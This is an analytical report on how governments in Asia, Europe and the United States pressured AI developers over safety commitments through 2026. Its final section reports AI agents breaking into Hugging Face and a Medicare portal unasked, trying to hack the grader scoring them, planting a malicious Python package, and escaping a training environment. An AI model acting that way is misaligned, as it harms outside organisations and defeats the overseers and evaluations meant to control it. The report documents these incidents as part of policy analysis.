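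| Indonesia, Grok | Effective safeguards | New limits after 4 days | After 22 days | Editing worldwide, generation local |
| Malaysia, Grok | Effective safeguards | New limits after 3 days | After 12 days | The same |
| UK, Grok on X | Compliance with online safety law | New limits after 2 days | No block | The same, plus later UK-only limits |

The 14 January change cannot be attributed to any one of these governments. It came four days after Indonesia's block, two days after the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation, and on the same day that California announced one. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and California's investigation was domestic, since xAI is an American company.

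No one has published how much the Asian markets were worth to xAI. Grok was free to use on X and had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in late 2025, but that figure isn't broken down by country. The blocks threatened more than Grok's income, since a government that had blocked Grok could have blocked X next.

Malaysia restored access after X confirmed that it had put the required safeguards in place, without saying what they were, as The Sun Malaysia noted. Indonesia received a letter promising stronger technical protection and restrictions on some features. Its ministry said it would test these claims and might block Grok again, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*. Outsiders can't easily check either settlement. A regulator has less leverage once it reopens its market, but unlike the hosts of the Seoul summit, it can close the market again.

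The British and European authorities were slower. Ofcom reported in October 2026 that it was still deciding whether X had broken the law, and the EU's investigation was still open in December. By then the EU had also banned AI tools for making intimate images of people without their consent, so xAI's early concessions had not prevented stricter rules.

### Changing a product or keeping it at home

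A company can change its product everywhere, change it only in the country that requires it, or leave that market. The choice depends largely on whether it can run different versions in different countries. In an invented example, a market brings in $40 million a year. Obeying its rules costs $5 million if the company changes the product only there, and $25 million if it changes the product worldwide, because some customers elsewhere prefer the old version.

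| What the company does | Market worth $40 million | Market worth $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the product locally | +35 | +5 |
| Changes the product worldwide | +15 | −15 |
| Withholds the product | 0 | 0 |

A company that can make separate versions of its product will change it only in the market that requires the change, whether that market is large or small. If it can't, it will follow a larger market's rules worldwide but withdraw the product from a smaller one. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of a large market's rules the Brussels effect, after the seat of the EU's institutions.

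Grok's image filter was easy to limit to certain countries because X can usually tell where a request comes from. Many frontier safety measures are harder to limit this way. A developer tests a model for help with biological weapons once, before release, so even if it runs the test to satisfy the EU, it has the results when it releases the model elsewhere. It could still switch off the resulting safeguards in countries that don't ask for them.

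Companies sometimes withhold products from a market. Google launched its chatbot Bard in more than 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after talks with the Irish privacy regulator. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release in the EU its upcoming multimodal models, which work with images as well as text, because it found regulation there unpredictable. A credible threat to leave gives a company some bargaining power, since local businesses would lose a product that their competitors abroad can use.

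Withholding a product from one market works much better for privacy than for catastrophic risk. Once OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, it stopped collecting data from users there, which was most of what the Garante wanted. But if a model can help someone plan a biological attack, keeping it out of Europe won't protect Europeans from an attacker who uses it elsewhere. A regulator worried about that danger has to get the developer to change the model or withhold it everywhere, which is a much bigger demand.

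### How the EU's code works

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Companies can choose to meet these duties by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all these companies, but its Safety and Security chapter is only for developers of the most advanced models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

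The code creates no new legal duties, as the law firm Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* points out. Signing mainly affects enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) says it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, which should make enforcement more predictable. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

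So C in the decision sum is much lower than it looks, because the law already requires the company to test its models and reduce their risks. Signing adds only the difference between the code's method and the company's own. C could even be negative for a company that would otherwise pay lawyers to defend its own method.

Under the safety chapter, a developer starts by writing a frontier safety framework, which sets out in advance how much risk it will accept, and giving it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. For each model, the developer then examines at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. It runs tests, generally with independent evaluators as well as its own staff, and adds safeguards. It may go ahead only if it judges the remaining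 risk acceptable. It must also protect the model's weights from theft, report serious incidents to the authorities by fixed deadlines, and, with some exceptions, send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of its EU release.

Much of this repeats the Seoul pledge, including its main weakness, that the company decides how much risk is acceptable. But the AI Office can read the company's reasoning and challenge it. The deadline for the model report also settles the question that Google and the British parliamentarians disagreed about. The public gains less, because the code mostly requires documents for the regulator and calls for published summaries only where they help to assess or reduce risk. Mistral, which still had no public framework in mid-2026, could in principle have given one to the AI Office.

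### Who signed

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. The list had 28 full signatories in April. Since then eight small organisations had left and one had joined, but no leading developer's status had changed. The Commission's page does not explain the departures.

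Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The refusal makes some sense if Meta feared that signing would commit it to more than a court would require. It also fits Meta's business, because people could then download its main models, and the company couldn't easily monitor or recall the copies. But an open licence doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk from the Act.

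xAI said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. It still has to meet the duties on copyright and transparency in some other way. The choice fits a company that wanted to be seen supporting safety, and also one that simply found the safety chapter the cheapest to follow. The chapter requires the link between risk thresholds and release decisions that the Future of Life Institute still found missing at xAI a year after it signed.

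No Chinese developer signed the code, although Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had all signed the Seoul pledge. The Act applies to Chinese companies that offer models in the EU, and the AI Office has included some in its inquiries, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The developers may have seen little benefit in a closer relationship with a regulator that might never reach them, or they may have been waiting for Beijing's approval. Nobody seems to have published their reasons.

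### What the EU can do to a company that falls short

For the first year the AI Office could only encourage compliance. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The limit is the higher of the two figures, so the €15 million applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

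The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of questions. One went to some of the most advanced developers and covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. The Commission has not named the recipients and, as of early December, appears to have issued no fines for breaking these rules.

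The AI Office has limited capacity. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). But a company can't count on delaying until it is too late for the office to fine it. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which several kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit on imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years.

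### Sales, fines or standing

A company may give way to a foreign regulator because it fears losing sales or being fined, or because it cares about its reputation abroad. The EU code allows the best comparison between companies, since they all faced the same choice at about the same time.

| Company | What it had at stake in the EU | Choice on the code |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Large businesses in cloud computing, software or advertising | Signed in full |
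| Anthropic, OpenAI | Sales of AI itself, many of them to businesses | Signed in full |
| Mistral | Its home market | Signed in full |
| Meta | A large advertising business; it gave away its main models | Refused |
| xAI | A smaller AI business; the EU was already investigating X | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai (Zhipu) | Many users abroad, probably modest European AI sales | Did not sign |

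Total European sales don't explain which developers signed. Google signed and Meta refused, though both earn a great deal from advertising in Europe. Sales of AI itself explain the choices better. Most of the full signatories sell models to European businesses, which need information from the developer to meet their own duties and may prefer a supplier that has signed. Meta had few such customers. But explanations like this are easy to find once the results are known, and this one relies heavily on one company.

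The Grok and ChatGPT cases are more direct evidence that fear of lost sales motivates developers, since xAI and OpenAI both made changes to regain access to markets that had closed to them. The direct losses were probably small, so fear that other countries would also block the products may have mattered more. Refusing to sign the EU code, by contrast, does not close any market to a developer.

Fear of fines is harder to assess. Meta's revenue topped $200 billion in 2025, according to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, so the maximum fine of 3% could exceed $6 billion. But the chance of having to pay it matters more than its size. By the time of inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, the EU had made 20 preliminary findings of a breach under its separate law on online platforms but had fined only three companies. It fined X €120 million, and the largest fine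 was €550 million. If Meta thought that refusing the code raised its risk of a $6 billion fine by one percentage point, its expected loss would rise by $60 million, which a company so large might well accept to keep its freedom over how it develops models.

There are too few cases to tell how much each of these motives matters. They do show that a regulator with power over access can get a company that has resisted milder requests to change fairly quickly, as Malaysia did, but not how often this happens. Most of the cases are known because a regulator acted publicly, so a developer that changed its product after a quiet warning, or ignored one without consequences, would probably not be among them. The large signatories also had legal departments and existing safety policies, which made signing easier whatever they stood to lose abroad.

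Britain provides the best hint that reputation matters by itself. Ofcom had no power to investigate images made in the standalone Grok app, because of a gap in the law. xAI still restricted the app in January after talks with Ofcom, and later stopped people in the UK from making pornographic images with it. The evidence isn't clean, because Ofcom was investigating X at the time and Parliament could close the gap. xAI had also been answering press inquiries about Grok with the automatic message "Legacy Media Lies", which suggests little concern for its reputation.

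AI developers have much more public standing to gain in some countries than in others. GlobeScan's *Why AI Companies Face Uneven Societal Trust across Markets* reports a survey of more than 30,000 people in 33 markets, who rated 21 types of company on how well they fulfil their responsibilities to society. AI companies ranked relatively high in China and Kenya, but far below technology companies in general in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. American developers therefore have a poor reputation to repair at home as well as abroad, and a promise made to impress the British public might be just as useful in the United States. Respondents rated AI companies as a group, so the survey can't show whether people think better of careful developers than careless ones.

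## January 2025 to June 2026: pressure from Washington

The American companies that signed the White House pledge in 2023 were doing what their government wanted. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the Biden executive order that had built on the pledge. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the new administration repealed earlier safety rules and ended mandatory reporting, which had required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. Companies could still keep their promises, but they could no longer expect the government's approval for doing so.

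Three weeks later governments and companies met in Paris for the summit at which the Seoul signatories' safety frameworks were due. Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech. Fifty-eight countries signed a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which contained no commitments for developers as specific as the Seoul pledge. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain complained that the text did too little on global governance and national security, so its refusal wasn't a rejection of safety.

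Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, found the same change of tone elsewhere. The G7 asked companies to test for biological threats in its 2023 code of conduct, but its 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". Leading AI companies made a pledge in Munich to protect elections, which expired at the end of 2024, and nobody replaced it. Britain and the United States removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes, and the American institute became responsible for guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

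Kraus attributes much, but not all, of this to Trump, who threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy had already opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Cédric O, a former French minister and a co-founder of Mistral, had warned that the Act could kill the company.

The pressure test requires foreign pressure to stay about the same while domestic pressure changes. In 2025 foreign governments were also asking for less, which makes the test harder to run.

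Even so, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI published their first frontier safety frameworks in the weeks after the repeal. They therefore kept a promise to two foreign governments after it had lost support at home. But the administration had not threatened anyone for publishing a framework, and writing one takes fairly little work.

Some developers removed other promises from their public materials. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a 2018 promise not to work on weapons or on surveillance that violates international norms. Anthropic took its account of the White House commitments off its website. After The Midas Project noticed, the company said it still stood by them.

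### California makes the framework compulsory

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Since January 2026 these companies have had to

- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model;
- tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury;
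- avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Several Seoul signatories have faced no penalty for failing to publish a framework, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one. The law doesn't define how much risk is too much, or require a developer to promise to hold a model back. A developer can also rewrite its framework, even to remove a promise to pause if its safeguards are inadequate, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

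The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 40 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the rate it reported in February 2026. The duty to be truthful may matter more, because a company that ignores its own framework now has to worry about prosecutors as well as critics.

Domestic pressure therefore pulled in two directions. In 2025 Congress considered banning most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the idea. In October Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, of "fear-mongering" and of seeking "regulatory capture" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

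### Permission to relax if a rival does

Several frameworks let a developer lower its safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones. Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the company's use of its safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

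OpenAI added its version in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the rival.

The case for these clauses is that a careful company that stops alone may only lose its customers to a careless one. This argument considers each company's added risk separately, which can mislead. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack (the figures are invented). When developers A and B both have strict safeguards, 2 of them get help. If B relaxes its safeguards, 20 do. If A then relaxes too, the number rises only to 22, because most of these attackers could already use B's model. A can fairly say that its decision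 made little difference. But if B now restores its safeguards, 20 attackers can still use A's model, so B can say that restoring them would make little difference either. Each company's weak safeguards add little risk when the other's are already weak, but together they let 20 more people get help.

OpenAI's conditions would limit this somewhat, since it promises to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to. But they might not prevent it, because OpenAI makes all the judgements itself.

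Anthropic wrote its clause before Trump won the 2024 election, so the change of government can't explain where the idea came from. The change may have made the clauses more attractive, though, because a company that expects no federal law to restrain its rivals has more reason to want a way out of its own promises.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. This was the best-known promise of its kind. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed it. Anthropic now promises to delay only if it holds a significant lead over its competitors and thinks the risk of catastrophe is serious.

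The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the strictest measures moved to the second category. In exchange, the company promised to disclose more: a public roadmap of safety goals, a risk report every three to six months, and outside review of those reports in some circumstances.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. Tests had not shown clearly whether models were dangerous enough to justify the strictest measures, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company could not meet some of the requirements for very capable models, such as protecting model weights from the best-resourced governments. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made no sense for Anthropic to make commitments alone while competitors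 raced ahead.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, was one of the more sympathetic critics. He told Time that he understood the change but took it as a sign that society was not prepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that alerts people to it.

Another objection to the condition about a significant lead is that the promise restrains a company when it has time to spare, but not in a close race, when it has the most reason to cut corners. To take another invented example, suppose a company considers six months a significant lead. If its nearest rival is nine months behind, the company can pause for three months and still have the lead it wants. If the rival is three months behind, the company never has to pause, however dangerous its model looks. Anthropic would answer that pausing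 in a close race achieves little, because the rival would build the dangerous model a few months later anyway. That may be right, but it would have been equally true in 2023, and many people valued the original promise because it applied regardless of what others did.

Washington's influence on this change is hard to determine. Anthropic blamed the political climate, and it released the new policy the same day the Pentagon gave it an ultimatum. A person familiar with the revision told reporters that the two were unrelated, which is plausible because a rewrite of that size takes months. The Pentagon also had not asked for anything related to pausing. Competition seems the likelier cause. The government contributed mainly by not adopting a rule that would have made Anthropic's rivals pause too.

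### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic and three other American developers each won a contract with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. The department later pressed all four to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", including weapons development and battlefield operations, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons, because it thought current models too unreliable for them, and for mass domestic surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of fundamental rights.

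Relations were already poor. In December Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to imagine that hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and that the company's models could help stop them. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that the answer outraged Michael.

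On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to allow unrestricted use of its technology or face penalties (Semafor's *Anthropic-Pentagon feud escalates* (2026)). Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he was labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a penalty the government normally reserves for companies from hostile countries. He also said no military contractor could do any business with the company.

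The formal notice, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was narrower than Hegseth's version. Amodei said that it covered only the use of Claude, the company's AI model, as a direct part of military contracts. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Microsoft believed it could keep working with Anthropic on other projects. Hegseth's version could have stopped Anthropic from training models, because Amazon and Google both supply it with computing power and sell to the military.

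Anthropic brought two lawsuits because the department had used two different laws. The results conflict, as Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for Congress.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, DC | None yet |
| 26 March | The California judge temporarily blocked one designation and Trump's order to agencies | The government's purchasing agency listed Claude again |
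| 27 August | The same judge permanently struck down that designation and Hegseth's wider ban on contractors | Contractors could use Claude outside military work |
| 25 September | The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation | The Pentagon could go on removing Claude from its systems |
| 13 October | Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider | The label stayed in force |

The California judge found that the department had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The appeals court, by two votes to one, rejected the claim of retaliation and found that the department had acted reasonably (CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). In November Michael told CNBC that the company was still a supply-chain risk.

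### What rivals, customers and foreign governments did

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it tightened the wording on surveillance a few days later after criticism. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. No other developer gave up Pentagon work to support Anthropic, although employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

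The public seems to have approved of Anthropic's refusal. On 28 February Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, while some people uninstalled ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's deal. Some defence contractors stopped using Claude and others waited. Technology trade groups complained to the administration, and senators from both parties criticised the label or the dispute (CNN, 2026).

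The size of the loss is disputed. The Pentagon contract was worth at most about 1.4% of the $14 billion yearly revenue rate that Anthropic announced in mid-February, and by May that rate had passed $47 billion. Anthropic nevertheless says that the blacklisting has cost it billions in lost business. The company could have grown even faster without the blacklisting, but outsiders cannot check the loss it claims.

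Foreign governments said less about the dispute, but the Financial Times reported in April that British officials had drawn up proposals to persuade Anthropic to expand in London. This suggests that defying Washington can bring some benefits abroad, as Putnam's and Guzman's arguments would predict. But Britain also has reason to attract a large AI company for jobs and tax revenue, whatever it thinks of the company's principles.

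Concern for its reputation abroad does not convincingly explain Anthropic's refusal. One of the two exceptions protected only Americans, so it offered nothing to customers in Germany or India. The wish for approval from staff and American customers is a better explanation, and so is the company's own conviction. When it refused, Anthropic could not have known that its app would top the charts, and it was risking its supply of computing power.

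Anthropic gave up its most famous safety promise in the same week that it defied the government over two others. In the decision sum, the difference is mostly in C, the cost of keeping the promise. The two exceptions affected one customer, and the main danger was punishment by the government. A pause would have affected the whole business. If it had cost a tenth of a year's revenue at February's rate, the loss would have been $1.4 billion, seven times the maximum value of the Pentagon contract, and Anthropic would also have lost ground to its rivals. It is also easier to tell whether a contract contains two specific exceptions than whether a company's safeguards are adequate, so Anthropic would have found it harder to give up the exceptions unnoticed.

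### New requests from New Delhi and Washington

The next summit in the series took place in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, ending as the Pentagon dispute reached a crisis. The United States had withheld its support from the second *International AI Safety Report*, which appeared shortly before the summit. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced voluntary commitments from leading foreign developers and Indian ones such as Sarvam AI. The companies would share anonymised figures on how people use AI, to help governments plan for its effects on jobs, and would improve testing in more languages and cultural settings.

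These commitments could do some good, since a safety filter that works in English may fail in Hindi, for example. But companies give up very little by keeping them, because a developer that wants Indian customers needs its models to work in Indian languages anyway. By Guzman's reasoning, a company therefore earns no reputation for reliability by keeping them.

On 2 June Trump asked for more in an executive order, under which developers can volunteer to give federal agencies up to 30 days with their most advanced models before release. He had postponed an earlier draft, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, and the White House then issued a slimmer version that ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

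| | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 | US order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asks of companies | Set risk thresholds, publish a framework, test models | Share figures on use, test in more languages and settings | Give agencies early access to the most advanced models |
| If a model looks too dangerous | The company holds it back | Nothing stated | The company still decides |
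| Who examines the model | Mostly the company | Mostly the company | Government agencies |
| What the public sees | The framework and reports on the model | Whatever figures companies share openly | Possibly nothing |

The US order addresses the Seoul pledge's main weakness by letting outsiders examine a developer's models. But it omits the promise to hold back a dangerous model, and little of what it produces is made public. A developer may also find it harder to refuse the US government, which can take away its contracts, than to refuse South Korea.

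### Export controls on Anthropic

The voluntary arrangement lasted ten days before the administration used compulsion. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and a more powerful version, Mythos 5, to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Amazon then reported a problem, and officials worried that people could bypass the models' safeguards and use them for cyberattacks.

On Friday 12 June, officials called Anthropic at 1:15 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic asked what the concern was, since the Commerce Department's review of Fable had found nothing significant. At 5:21 p.m. it learned that the government was imposing export controls, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models inside or outside the United States. The company switched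 both models off for everyone.

Accounts differ on why the government imposed the export controls. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Officials reportedly also suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos (Albergotti, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). The White House had already threatened controls over a foreign company's access, but a source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic had ended that access without being threatened (*They screwed us*, 2026). The same source denied that Anthropic had refused to fix the later problem. The government has not published the order, so outsiders can't check its stated grounds.

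After a year and a half of asking for less caution, Washington was now demanding more from a developer. Some of its critics thought this was the wrong kind of caution. Leaders from companies including Nvidia and Adobe signed a letter arguing that defenders depended on the developer's models and that other models could find security flaws too (The Daily Upside).

Trump softened his stance on Anthropic after meeting Amodei at the G7 summit in France. Asked whether the company was a threat to national security, he replied, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe" (Quartz, 2026). On 26 June the government let some American companies use Mythos again. On 30 June it lifted the controls, which had lasted 18 days, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable the next day.

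OpenAI had evidently taken note of the export ban on Anthropic's model. It gave its own new model only a limited release on 26 June and agreed to let the administration screen the users, according to *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026). No pledge had required this. It is some of the clearest evidence from these eighteen months that fear of the home government changes what developers do, although OpenAI may also have had its own concerns about the model.

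Foreign customers lost a product because of a dispute they had no part in. Axios concluded that the episode could discourage governments and companies abroad from building their future on American AI. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) noted that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption. Axios made these predictions within days of the episode, without measurements of lost sales. If they are right, an American developer's reputation abroad depends partly on how its government behaves, and the developer can do little about that by making promises.

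The episode also changes how large foreign sales affect the decision sum. In the earlier example, a strict promise gave company A an F of $180 million by making it 3 percentage points less likely to lose its foreign sales. Suppose the promise also annoys the home government and raises the chance that export controls will end those sales by the same 3 points. D then rises by $180 million, from 20 to 200, the figure at which company A refused in the hostile case. Doubling its foreign sales would double both $180 million amounts, so the promise would be no more worthwhile. A company with large foreign sales therefore has more reason to please foreign governments, but its own government can also punish it more easily.

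Michael has since said that export controls are an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He claimed in October that the government imposed controls on Anthropic within two hours of the company refusing to withdraw a jailbroken model (Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). According to the newspaper's timeline, the order came about four hours after the first call, so he is right only if Anthropic refused well after the 90-minute deadline. Either way, the government cut off the company's foreign customers in an afternoon, while the EU spent years preparing its powers to restrict a model.

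## July to November 2026: incidents at outside organisations and the promises that followed

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, an American technology company, although nobody had asked them to. They also tried to hack the "grader" scoring their performance, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage.

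Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three outside organisations during security tests. One of these models, Mythos 5, had put a malicious package into the public library of Python software (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). In June, an unreleased OpenAI model had also entered a private statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Amodei wrote that similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, and METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on industry-wide patterns.

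After the incidents, the Australian government could object that a company's software had broken into a government system. This was a much stronger complaint than any foreign one before it, including British parliamentarians' criticism of Google in 2025 over a late document.

### Pauses, delays and closer monitoring

In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it. OpenAI later claimed that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

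Anthropic announced its own slowdown on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had delayed the start of pretraining (the initial stage of training) for its next frontier model from November to January. It was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety work, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company had postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards, and had limited its staff's use of another while testing continued.

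| Date in 2026 | What the company did or promised | What it costs | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models | Time, and perhaps ground lost to rivals | Hardly |
| By 6 October | OpenAI began monitoring training in real time and reviewing old agent tests | Staff time and computing power | Only when it reports a breach |
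| By 6 October | OpenAI promised to tell victims of a breach immediately | Little money, some embarrassment | Victims can compare the dates |
| 15 October | Anthropic gave six METR staff access like an employee's | Some risk to its secrets | Yes, because METR can publish |
| 30 November | Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Time | Not without inside access |
| 30 November | Anthropic moved over 100 technical staff to safety work | Slower work on capabilities | Not without inside access |
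| 30 November | Anthropic postponed the release of some models | Delayed sales | Partly: nobody outside knows the original date |
| 30 November | Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Two weeks per model | Not without inside access |

The measures that probably cost the most are also among the hardest to check. Only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have begun pretraining, and a company could describe a delay as a safety measure when it was really waiting for chips.

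Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and he says Anthropic will extend it if its safety work is not good enough by January (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). Six weeks could use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

But the delay looks small beside Anthropic's recent acceleration. In November, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, Anthropic would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92. The delay won't stop all progress, because smaller research projects are continuing. METR calls its estimate very uncertain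 and gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, but even at 1.3 times, those 46 weeks would bring as much progress as about 60 weeks at the old pace.

The 14-day wait is meant to give researchers time to examine a new model before it helps to build its successor. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds it so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. If Anthropic is six generations of models away from a dangerous level of capability, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which would add up to 12 to 18 months over six generations.

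Anthropic had explained in June why it would not go further alone. According to Quartz, it argued that a credible slowdown needs several well-resourced developers, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others have stopped. A company that believes this would offer to wait 14 days by itself and ask everyone to wait 90, but so would a company that wanted to appear careful while giving up little. We therefore can't infer Anthropic's motive from the length of the wait.

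### OpenAI apologises to Australia

OpenAI found out about the Medicare breach in August, while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face hack. It told the Australian government on 10 September by e-mailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. That was 84 days after the breach and at least ten days after OpenAI learnt of it. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the breach public later in September and said the delay had deeply disappointed him.

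On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, began his appearance before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney by apologising: "Our response here was not good enough." Committee members asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers. Kwon agreed that it should have, and said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

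He told the inquiry that OpenAI

- now notifies victims immediately, even when it doesn't fully understand what happened;
- monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in a way they shouldn't;
- is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches;
- is setting up a taskforce in Australia on managing the risks of more capable AI;
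- would support a legal duty to report such incidents.

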